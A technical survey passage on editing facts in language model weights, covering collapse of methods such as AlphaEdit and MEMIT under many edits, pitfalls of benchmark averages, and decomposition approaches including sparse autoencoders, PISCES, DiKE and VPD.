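Gu and colleagues proposed RECT to reduce the side effects of editing. It keeps only the entries of an update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. They report that it greatly reduced the side effects while keeping more than 94% of the editing performance. RECT has performed much worse in later tests with longer sequences of edits.

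*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described two phases of decline as edits accumulate. The model first slowly loses earlier edits and some of its ability at other tasks. Then it abruptly stops producing coherent text, and further edits no longer work. A benchmark result from the gradual phase is therefore a poor predictor of the model's performance after a few hundred more edits.

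Different abilities can also fail at different times. When Liu, Sun and colleagues made 1,500 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, accuracy fell to zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Question-answering accuracy fell significantly, but not to zero. Multiple-choice exams probably show damage late, because each question needs only one correct letter, while a working program needs many correct tokens in a row.

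Instruction following and formatting need their own tests too, because a test that checks only whether the final answer is right could miss damage to them. *MedKIT* (2026) compares modified versions of five models with the originals on a broad set of capabilities. Large weight updates reduced factual knowledge and robustness in reasoning, and made models worse at following instructions, keeping to a format and citing sources. A second approach, which the paper calls augmented editing, largely preserved knowledge and reasoning but still harmed instruction following and formatting.

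Benchmarks can't detect the loss of an ability they don't test. Anand examined one such ability, deciding which document to believe about facts that nobody had edited. In the most realistic version of this test, a search system gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question. The model's accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after 1,000 edits with gentle LoRA, although its MMLU score did not change. Real searches would rarely return such a difficult mix, so this is a stress test and not an estimate of everyday errors.

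Small benchmark differences may also be due to chance. Anand's MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a test of 400 questions. MEMIT's fall from 62.75% to 60.50% would then be a difference of nine questions.

### Averages over several benchmarks

Averaging benchmarks creates further problems, because a gain on one can offset losses on others. Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, using questions from QAEdit, and the model collapsed. Its accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, fell from 79.5% to 23.0%, and it got nothing right on CoQA, which tests conversational question answering. But its exact-match accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, rose from 9.9% to 50.1%.

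About half the questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the passage, and a model that never gives a usable answer can get credit for all of them, so the collapsed model's score there surely doesn't reflect better reading. Its average over all the tests was 18.1%, which came entirely from this effect and from near-chance scores on multiple-choice questions. There is no sign that any of the original model's ability remained, though the average might suggest that about half did.

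Published averages can also be wrong. Li and colleagues report an average of 38.0% for the unedited model, but the eight scores they list average 35.5%. If those scores are correct, their method appears to cause almost no loss, and the printed average overstates the loss. One of the eight scores could instead be the misprint.

He and colleagues report that ten RECT edits lowered a model's average on five maths tests by 8.37 points. Most of the drop comes from AMC, where the score fell from 68.67% to 33.02%. The edited model's reported score on AIME 2024 is also 33.02%, so the AMC figure may well be a copying error. On the other four tests, the average loss was about 1.6 points.

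*EngramEdit* (2026) also averages the absolute size of each change, so that a gain on one task doesn't cancel a loss on another. After 5,000 CounterFact edits with its method, the mean score on six tasks stayed above 96% of its original value, but the score on one of them, MRPC, fell further. Readers still need the individual scores to find such exceptions.

### Collapse in newer models

Newer models and methods haven't made collapse rare. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, applied 500 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each edit inserted a passage of text instead of a fact triple, which is a harder task. They measured accuracy on three language tasks after every 100 edits:

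- With their own method, ManiEdit, accuracy hardly changed. It went from 93.8% to 94.2% on judging sentiment, from 83.6% to 82.5% on judging grammar, and stayed at 76.5% on recognising paraphrases.
- AnyEdit, a method for long passages, and RECT had fallen to nearly zero on all three tasks by the first check, after 100 edits.
- MOSE, the method that multiplies weights by orthogonal matrices, had lost much of its accuracy by 200 edits and was near zero by 500.

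They write that all the rival methods collapse within 100 to 200 edits, but their own curves for MOSE show a slower decline. Each of the three tasks has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Scores near zero mean the models had stopped giving usable answers, so the tests can't show whether any underlying ability was left.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, as did Liu, Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues. This is normal practice, but researchers have more reason to find good settings for their own method than for competing ones. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings and to the model's architecture, so unsuitable settings could account for some of the reported collapses.

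Comparisons by researchers who don't propose a new way to change the weights are therefore useful. Anand and colleagues compared twelve methods, but the system they recommend, which retrieves facts and adds them to the prompt, is their own. They used the published settings, except that they cut the sample for estimating ordinary keys from 100,000 to 20,000, which may have put MEMIT and AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. A paper by Ren and colleagues shares several authors with that study and repeats many of its numbers, so it is more an extension than a separate confirmation. It adds broader tests, including hard science questions, and again finds that most methods collapse after many edits while AlphaEdit holds up better.

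The table gives scores in per cent. The maths figure is the average of the five tests, and the reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Tested by | Model | Method | Edits | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Reasoning model | ROME | 10 | Maths | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| He and colleagues | Reasoning model | ROME | 100 | Maths | 53.5 | 0.0 |
| He and colleagues | Reasoning model | AlphaEdit | 100 | Maths | 53.5 | 53.1 |
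| Anand | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | MMLU | 62.8 | 27.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | C-Eval | 79.5 | 23.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | 1,000 | C-Eval | 79.5 | 75.9 |

The results for AlphaEdit differ greatly, but the study that found no damage stopped at 100 edits and used another model. The two tests on Qwen agree, and Yang and colleagues also saw AlphaEdit lose accuracy on programming and science questions when they compared it with FisherEdit. MEMIT's results also depended on the model. Anand found only a small fall in MMLU accuracy on Qwen, but on Mistral-7B-Instruct accuracy dropped to 24.3%, about the level of guessing.

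### Plotting success against damage

Most papers report one result per method, at one setting. This makes it hard to compare a strong edit that does some damage with a weak one that does little. Nearly every method has a setting that adjusts the balance between edit strength and damage. MEMIT has the weight $\lambda$ on old associations, fine-tuning has its learning rate, and a researcher can multiply a ROME update by any number between 0 and 1. In EtCon, a threshold limits how far training can shift the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues found that raising this threshold improved reliability and generality but lowered locality, which dropped sharply at the highest value they tried.

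A fairer comparison would plot edit success against damage over a range of such settings:

1. Score the unedited model on every test. This gives the starting point of each curve, and scoring it twice shows how much the results vary without any edit.
2. Apply the same edits with each method at five or more strengths. Put success on the vertical axis, preferably for reworded questions with freely generated answers, and damage on the horizontal axis. Make a separate plot for each kind of damage, so that no average can hide a loss.
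3. Repeat this for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more edits, and shuffle their order. Anand made the same 1,000 edits to Mistral in three different orders with gentle LoRA, and the harm to the model's judgement of documents varied more than threefold.
4. Include fine-tuning as a baseline, and put as much effort into choosing its settings as into the new method's.
5. Add random changes of the same size to the same layers, to separate the effect of an edit's content from the effect of disturbing the weights.

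Suppose that after 1,000 edits, method A succeeds on 95% of reworded questions and lowers the model's coding test score by 6 points, while method B succeeds on 70% and lowers the score by 1 point. These results don't show which method is more precise. If a weaker setting lets A succeed on 70% while lowering the score by only half a point, A is better at that level of success, and B looked safer only because fewer of its edits worked. If A still lowers the score by 4 points at 70% success, B is better for anyone who can accept more failed edits.

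The damage from fine-tuning varies so much that almost any editing method will look precise next to a badly tuned fine-tuning baseline. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning destroyed maths and coding ability after 100 edits. Li and colleagues' version lost only 3.6 points on C-Eval after 1,000 edits, though just 14.6% of its edits worked. Anand's gentle LoRA left MMLU accuracy unchanged on Qwen, while a more aggressive version reduced it to chance on Mistral.

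The size of a weight change is a poor substitute for measuring its effects. As a control, Anand added random noise of the same size as the gentle LoRA update, and perplexity rose only from 9.80 to 9.90, compared with 28.96 for LoRA itself. Tests also need enough edits to reach the point of failure. If Liu, Sun and colleagues had stopped at 1,000 zsRE edits, they would have recorded 93% reliability for AlphaEdit and missed its collapse over the next thousand.

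## Why precise editing is said to need decomposition, and edits made by decomposing activations

ROME, MEMIT and their successors change a weight matrix without first finding out what its parts do. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that this may be why the edits are imprecise. In outline, their argument is:

1. Layers, attention heads and neurons each serve many functions, so changing one of them also affects functions that have nothing to do with the edit.
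2. A precise edit has to isolate the mechanism that corresponds to one piece of knowledge.
3. Progress in editing may therefore depend on better decomposition, meaning methods that split a network into parts that match its mechanisms.

Good evidence supports the first step. The neuron that responded to both the verb "press" and the news media is typical, and Sharkey and colleagues cite similar findings for attention heads. They also cite signs that some representations span several layers. They take the flaws that Thibodeau and Hase found in ROME to mean that researchers have not yet found the right components to edit.

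The second step is less secure, because an edit can change one fact and leave others intact without isolating the mechanism behind it. In the two-dimensional example, ROME kept the Colosseum's location as Rome, although the matrix it edited also stored that fact. The argument is stronger for facts about the same subject, because they share a key and an edit has to separate them within the vector that the matrix returns.

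Sharkey and colleagues add that decomposition alone wouldn't be enough, because an editor would also need a good description of what each part does to know how to change it. They consider deletion easier than editing, since it only requires finding a mechanism and disabling it. A method that erases knowledge cleanly is therefore encouraging for editing, but doesn't show that the method can also edit knowledge precisely.

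Sharkey and colleagues also say the whole approach might fail because knowledge may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms. If a model has one mechanism that retrieves the city of any landmark, the tower's location would be one of thousands of answers it can give, and even a perfect decomposition would contain no part for that fact alone. They hope that interpretability research will at least show which edits are realistic.

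### Sparse autoencoders

The most popular tool for decomposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its standard form, it computes

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_x) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d\, g + b_d$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ turns $x$ into a much longer vector $g$, whose entries show how active each feature is. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from the active ones. The vectors $b_x$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. Training minimises

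$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|g\|_1\Big)$$

over a large set $X$ of activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of $g$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers hope that features which are rarely active will turn out to match single concepts.

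The earlier example of superposition had directions for Paris, Rome and Berlin in a space with only two dimensions. An autoencoder that used these three directions in both matrices, with all offsets at zero, would turn the vector for Paris into $g = (1, 0, 0)$ and reconstruct it exactly. To replace Paris with Rome, a researcher could change $g$ to $(0, 1, 0)$ and decode it. But for a text about both Paris and Rome, the autoencoder gives $g = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the reconstruction is half as long as the original vector. Real autoencoders also make errors of this kind, and the penalty on $g$ adds to them by pushing activations towards zero.

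### Whether the features separate a subject's attributes

For editing, the important question is whether an autoencoder can separate one subject's attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, with five types of subject, including 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates. Each city has six attributes, such as its country, language and time zone.

The test swaps features between two prompts. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features encode a city's continent. The model processes "Paris is in the continent of", but with those features set to the values they have when the model reads "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score for an attribute is

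$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

where Cause is how often the swap changes the intended attribute to the other subject's value, and Iso is how often the remaining attributes stay the same, averaged over those attributes.

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama2-7B, including an autoencoder with 16,384 features. Their own version of distributed alignment search (DAS) performed best. DAS learns to rotate the activation vector so that a few of its coordinates carry the chosen attribute. The rotation is exactly reversible, so it causes no reconstruction error. Unlike an autoencoder, DAS learns from examples of the answers the model should give after a swap. Their version also learns to leave the other attributes unchanged.

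In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran a narrower test with four publicly available autoencoders. They tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. For every method, they trained a mask to choose which features to swap. They used the model's own neurons as a baseline and DAS as an estimate of the best possible result. The table gives the percentage scores for changing the country. "Knowledge kept" is how often the model still answered correctly when the researchers replaced its activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction without swapping any features.

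| Features | Score, layer 1 | Knowledge kept, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Knowledge kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 73 | 95 | 70 | 88 |
| Bloom autoencoder | 43 | 56 | 64 | 77 |
| Apollo autoencoder, first version | 54 | 67 | 44 | 83 |
| Apollo autoencoder, second version | 59 | 1 | 44 | 84 |

Only the OpenAI autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero, did about as well as neurons. The 1% for the second Apollo autoencoder may be an error, since 86% of swaps using the same autoencoder produced the right country.

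Even a score of about 70 indicates little separation. To change the country, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons in layer 1, which is close to replacing the city's whole vector. The country then changed correctly in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed correct in only 46%, and some of those cases were probably pairs of cities on the same continent.

The high DAS scores suggest that GPT-2 small does represent country and continent in separable directions, which the autoencoders failed to find. However, the test used only 40 cities, all with single-token names, and the same cities appeared in training and testing. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a method that searches for directions with the desired effect can find dormant pathways, so a high score doesn't prove that the model normally uses those directions.

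Country and continent are also an odd pair to separate for editing. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a model that answered "Japan" and "Europe" would pass this test but fail a test of ripple effects. The Eiffel Tower's location and height would be a better pair, because neither follows from the other.

More recent autoencoders haven't clearly solved the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used RAVEL's country task to select features from three autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. The procedure was meant to find the smallest set that could change a city's country, but it chose 2,828 features from one autoencoder, 3,654 from another and 12,900 from the third. For comparison, 2,828 features is more than ten for every country in the world.

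Hoang and colleagues then removed these features one at a time and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed in different contexts. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 changed the scores in a consistent direction. Consistency is a demanding standard, since removing a feature for France should affect a question about language differently from one about countries. Between 14% and 36% of the features, depending on the autoencoder, had effects that varied in a simpler, more structured way. They found no clear pattern for most of the others, so an editor could not easily predict what changing those features would do.

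Autoencoders have done better at separating broad topics. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to recognise, for example, a person's profession from a model's activations. They then removed up to 50 autoencoder features linked to one class and checked whether this harmed the classifier for that class more than the others. The best autoencoders did well on this test, but it did not examine the model's own answers, or whether autoencoders can separate two facts about the same person as well as two professions.

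### PISCES: erasing a concept from the weights

The first attempts to remove knowledge using autoencoder features changed only activations. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this in 2024, and Sharkey and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such methods were not yet competitive with other forms of unlearning. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) list further problems: changing features while the model runs can make its text less coherent, the large dictionaries slow the model down, and anyone who has the weights can leave the intervention out.

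Their method, PISCES, uses the features to rewrite the weights instead. Because an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' value vectors $v_i$, an autoencoder trained on the outputs should also be able to decompose the value vectors themselves. PISCES does this in four steps:

1. It multiplies each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and looks for features that mainly promote or suppress words related to the concept, such as Harry Potter. A person then checks the selection.
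2. It runs every value vector $v_i$ through the encoder to find $g_{if}$, the activation of each selected feature $f$ in that vector. Let $\hat g_f$ be the highest activation of feature $f$ in any value vector.
3. Wherever $g_{if} \ge \tau\,\hat g_f$, it replaces $g_{if}$ with $-\mu\,\hat g_f$. The threshold $\tau$ determines how many vectors change, and $\mu$ determines how strongly.
4. It decodes the changed activations and puts the resulting vectors into the weight matrix.

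Suppose the highest activation of a feature is 8, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.25$. A value vector with an activation of 6 is above the threshold of 4, so PISCES changes the 6 to −2. It leaves a vector with an activation of 3 unchanged, because each reconstruction adds a small error and rewriting all the vectors below the threshold could damage the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models, trying 100 settings for each method. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two unlearning methods that fine-tune the model, RMU and ELM. Every score in the table is a percentage of the unedited model's score. "Similar topics" covers questions on related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. To test relearning, shown in the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept that did not contain the answers,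 then repeated the questions. Lower scores are better in the concept and relearning columns.

| Model | Method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
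| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, the differences between PISCES and RMU in the first three columns are well within the margins of error. In the relearning test, however, RMU's model recovered most of the concept and PISCES's model recovered much less, which suggests that PISCES removed more of the knowledge instead of only blocking its use. On Gemma, MEMIT did about as well as PISCES in the relearning test, but it also destroyed much of the model's general ability.

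PISCES depends heavily on the quality of the features. It worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball, which had clear features in the autoencoder, and less well for uranium, which did not. Across the eleven concepts, erasure tended to be more complete when the features matched the concept more closely (the correlation between match and remaining accuracy was −0.72). MMLU scores tended to be lower when erasing a concept required changing more features, probably because reconstruction errors accumulated.

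PISCES provides some support for decomposition, but it only deletes whole concepts and doesn't insert new answers. A concept is much broader than a fact triple. A feature for Paris would presumably be active for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and the capital of France, so removing it would affect all three. The comparison with MEMIT and AlphaEdit is also a little unfair, since both were designed to change individual facts.

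### DiKE: splitting the subject's vector

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents DiKE, a method that inserts new facts and aims to change one fact about a subject without changing the others. It trains a small network to split the subject's vector into a part related to the edit and a part unrelated to it.

Let $h_s$ be the model's vector at the last token of the subject, and $h_r$ its vector at the end of the prompt, which carries information about the relation. The two parts are

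$$z_{\text{rel}} = \mathrm{GELU}(A_1 h_s + A_2 h_r), \qquad z_{\text{un}} = \mathrm{GELU}(B_1 h_s + B_2 h_r)$$

and a further step puts them back together as $\hat h_s = D_1 z_{\text{rel}} + D_2 z_{\text{un}}$. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and training sets all six matrices.

Training uses known facts. The model should still be able to give the tower's location when $z_{\text{rel}}$ replaces the tower's vector, and its height and architect when $z_{\text{un}}$ replaces it. Other terms in the training objective push the two parts away from each other and penalise errors in $\hat h_s$. Zhang and colleagues train this network once for each model and reuse it for every edit.

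To edit a fact, DiKE searches for a change to $z_{\text{rel}}$ that makes the model give the new answer, while keeping $z_{\text{un}}$ fixed. This determines the new value $v_*$ and the gap $r$. DiKE then looks for an update $\Delta$ to the weight matrix that minimises

$$\|\Delta k_* - r\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \|B_1 \Delta k_*\|^2 + \|B_1 \Delta K_0\|^2$$

where the columns of $K_0$ are ordinary keys. The first two terms are the same as in MEMIT. The third penalises changes to the unrelated part of the edited subject's vector, and the fourth does the same for the ordinary keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives

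$$(I + B_1^\top B_1)\,\Delta\,(K_0K_0^\top + k_*k_*^\top) = r\,k_*^\top$$

and solving for $\Delta$ leads to

$$W' = W + (I + B_1^\top B_1)^{-1}\,\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$ is the update that MEMIT would make for the same $r$. The extra matrix leaves the update's read direction alone and changes only what the update writes. It weakens the directions that $B_1$ uses to compute the unrelated part.

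In the two-dimensional example, the tower's edit had $r = (-1, 1)$. Suppose $B_1^\top B_1$ is diagonal with entries 0 and 4, meaning the second direction also carries unrelated information. The extra matrix is then diagonal with entries 1 and 0.2, and $r$ becomes $(-1, 0.2)$. The edit still removes "Paris" but adds only a fifth of "Rome". Protecting other facts about the tower therefore weakens the edit wherever those facts share directions with the new answer.

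The protection is less specific than the name suggests, because the extra matrix is the same for every relation. To get a simple formula, Zhang and colleagues leave out GELU when they compare the unrelated part before and after the edit. The term $B_2 h_r$ is then the same in both cases and cancels. As a result, the matrix weakens the same directions whether the edit changes the tower's location or its height, even though the height is unrelated to the first edit and is the target of the second. The relation affects the update only through the search for $v_*$.

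Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, FINE-KED, to test whether a model retains other facts about the edited subject. After an edit that changes who is president of the United States, for example, the model should still give Washington as the capital. The questions have three levels of difficulty, depending on how similar their relation is to the edited one. The table gives the average percentage over the three levels. MEMIT-C is a version of MEMIT that receives several other facts about the subject with each edit and is designed to preserve them.

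| Method | GPT-J, reliability | GPT-J, other facts | Llama-3-8B, reliability | Llama-3-8B, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.7 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 65.9 | 100.0 | 62.8 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.8 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 59.7 | 98.7 | 61.5 |
| MEMIT-C | 99.8 | 65.9 | 97.2 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.9 | 57.2 | 98.2 | 65.6 |
| DiKE | 99.1 | 71.3 | 99.1 | 70.6 |

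DiKE preserved more than any other method, but it still scored 10 points below the unedited model on Llama and 16 points below on GPT-J. MEMIT-C achieved about half of DiKE's improvement over MEMIT without decomposing anything. However, MEMIT-C requires someone to supply the extra facts for every edit, while DiKE needs them only during training. Only 1.39% of subjects appeared in both DiKE's training data and the test, so DiKE had not simply memorised the answers.

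Fine-tuning preserved other facts about the subject better than ROME did, but on CounterFact it damaged facts about neighbouring subjects. Locality on Llama fell from 85.9% before editing to 7.0%. DiKE did well on both kinds of test. Its locality in the same setting was 82.8%, compared with 80.9% for MEMIT.

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues made up to eight edits to the same subject at once. DiKE's reliability stayed close to 100% in most cases, and it preserved more of the subject's other facts than competing methods did, while ROME's results got much worse. DiKE performed substantially worse when it searched for a change to the original vector instead of $z_{\text{rel}}$, so the split itself seems to help.

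These results support part of the argument for decomposition by showing that separating a subject's attributes can reduce damage to its other facts. But DiKE uses labelled facts to split one vector into two parts, and does not try to divide the network into parts that each do one job. Like DAS, it succeeds because the researchers specify what to separate.

### Limits of decomposing activations

An edit based on a decomposition is only as accurate as the decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. In a similar test on GPT-2 small, performance fell by 10% with autoencoders trained on task-specific data and by 40% with autoencoders trained on general text.

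Researchers who change only activations can add the reconstruction error back after changing a feature, as Hoang and colleagues did in one of their experiments. This protects the rest of the model's behaviour, but it also restores any information about the old fact that the features missed. In DiKE, the error can end up in the weights. By its formulas, $r$ is the difference between the new subject vector and the original $h_s$, so if $\hat h_s$ doesn't match $h_s$ exactly, the update is computed to write the mismatch into the matrix along with the new fact.

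A larger dictionary reduces the error but also changes the features. One feature for European capitals might split into separate features for Paris, Rome and Berlin. In a related problem called feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one covers the case. The feature for European capitals might then be active for Rome and Berlin but not for Paris, and an editor who changed it would miss Paris without noticing. In the extreme, a dictionary could eliminate the error by having one feature for every example in the data, but those features wouldn't explain anything.

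The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on chats had good features for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on ordinary text did not. Hoang and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders whose encoders and decoders stayed at random values performed about as well as fully trained ones in tests of causal editing. If this holds up, success in such tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real parts.

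Finally, sparse autoencoders describe the vectors that pass through a network, not the weights that compute them. A feature can show that a vector contains "Paris" without showing which weights put it there or which later weights use it. PISCES partly avoids this problem by applying the features to value vectors, which are themselves weights. But it changes only the vector each neuron outputs. It doesn't change the weights in $W_{\text{up}}$, which determine when the neuron becomes active, or the attention heads that may also store the fact. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid the problem by splitting the weight matrices directly.

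## Decomposing the weights, and edits made with the parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weight matrices into simpler matrices that add up to the originals. Because each piece consists of weights, an editor can change it directly, without first translating a feature of the activations into a change to the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) and used it to split a whole language model, though a very small one. Its oldest predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used pieces as large as the entire network and judged their importance from gradients, so it needed too much computation for anything beyond toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) then introduced rank-one pieces and tested them by removing random combinations, and VPD adds a search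 for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

### How VPD splits a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. For an input $x$, it adds $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ to the matrix's output, so $v_c$ is its read direction and $u_c$ its write direction. A ROME update is also an outer product of two vectors. The matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets them represent features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and training keeps it small.

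The subcomponents and the remainder $\Delta$ sum exactly to the original weights. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction errors can end up in the edited weights. Changing one subcomponent leaves the others and $\Delta$ unchanged.

But many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. In the two-dimensional example, the identity matrix stored the locations of the Eiffel Tower, with key $(1, 0)$, and the Colosseum, with key $(0, 1)$. One way to split it is

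$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here each landmark has its own piece. Changing the tower's write direction from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ moves the tower to Rome and produces the same matrix as ROME did. But the identity can also be split into one piece that reads and writes along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and another that reads and writes along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Both pieces contribute to both landmarks, so changing either would disturb the Colosseum as well as the tower.

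VPD optimizes for a split in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible, which requires estimating which ones each token needs. Removing every subcomponent in turn at every token would take far too long, so VPD trains a second network to predict the results. This causal-importance network takes the model's activations as input and gives each subcomponent a value $g_{t,c}$ between 0 and 1 at each token $t$. A value of 0 means removing the subcomponent there should not affect the model's output, and a value of 1 means the model needs it in full. The remainder always has importance 0.

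The minimality loss then penalises the total importance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c} |g_{t,c}|^p$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $p$ is a positive number and the inner sum covers the subcomponents of all the matrices. Without this loss, the network could call every subcomponent important everywhere, and any split would do.

The loss also creates the opposite risk, that the network will assign low importance to something the model needs. VPD checks for this by ablation. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ anywhere between its importance and 1, and the remainder by a mask between 0 and 1:

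$$W'(m) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad m_c \in [g_c, 1]$$

It then runs the model with these weights and penalises the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays in place, while one with importance 0 can be removed fully, partly or not at all.

Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once is not a sufficient test, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose two extra subcomponents add $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ to the Colosseum's output. Removing both has no effect, so both would pass as unimportant, but changing only one of them would change the Colosseum's output. Random masks would expose this pair, but they may miss a rare harmful combination among thousands of subcomponents. VPD therefore also uses gradient ascent to search for the masks that do the most damage.

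Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of what these ablations rule out. Someone could invent a separate piece for every text in the training data that produces the right output for that text alone, then add one last piece to make the sum correct. Each text would need only one piece, but the pieces would reveal nothing about how the model works. This decomposition fails when the masks leave some of the other pieces partly active, because those pieces interfere with the output.

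Rank-one pieces can also do more than one job. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents with two unrelated functions, depending on whether $v_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive or strongly negative. To discourage this, they penalise subcomponents that are important on many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{c} |g_{t,c}|^p \log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{t'} |g_{t',c}|^p\Big)$$

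If one subcomponent has importance 1 on 100 tokens, it contributes $100 \log_2 101 \approx 666$ to the double sum. Two subcomponents that each cover 50 of those tokens contribute about 567 together, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, or that their other losses are the best choices.

### How many parts one prediction uses

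They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, and then applied VPD to it. The decomposition covered 24 matrices and ended with about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of these were needed for each token.

Using only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's average prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Editing can avoid this increase because the edited model keeps all its subcomponents. But the increase shows that the causal-importance network leaves out some subcomponents that affect predictions.

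The model is too small to be a good test of factual recall. The closest thing to a stored association that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces is the link between "princess" and female pronouns. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to reproduce this prediction, with a higher probability of 0.895. They form two short pathways, one that carries information about gender from "princess" to the next word and one that responds to the verb.

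When adversarial masks are applied to the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005, so these six are a weaker target for an edit than they seem. To find a more robust set, the researchers repeated the selection with adversarial ablation, which kept 150 subcomponents. Of these, 95 also appeared at the same position when the model predicted "his" after "The prince lost".

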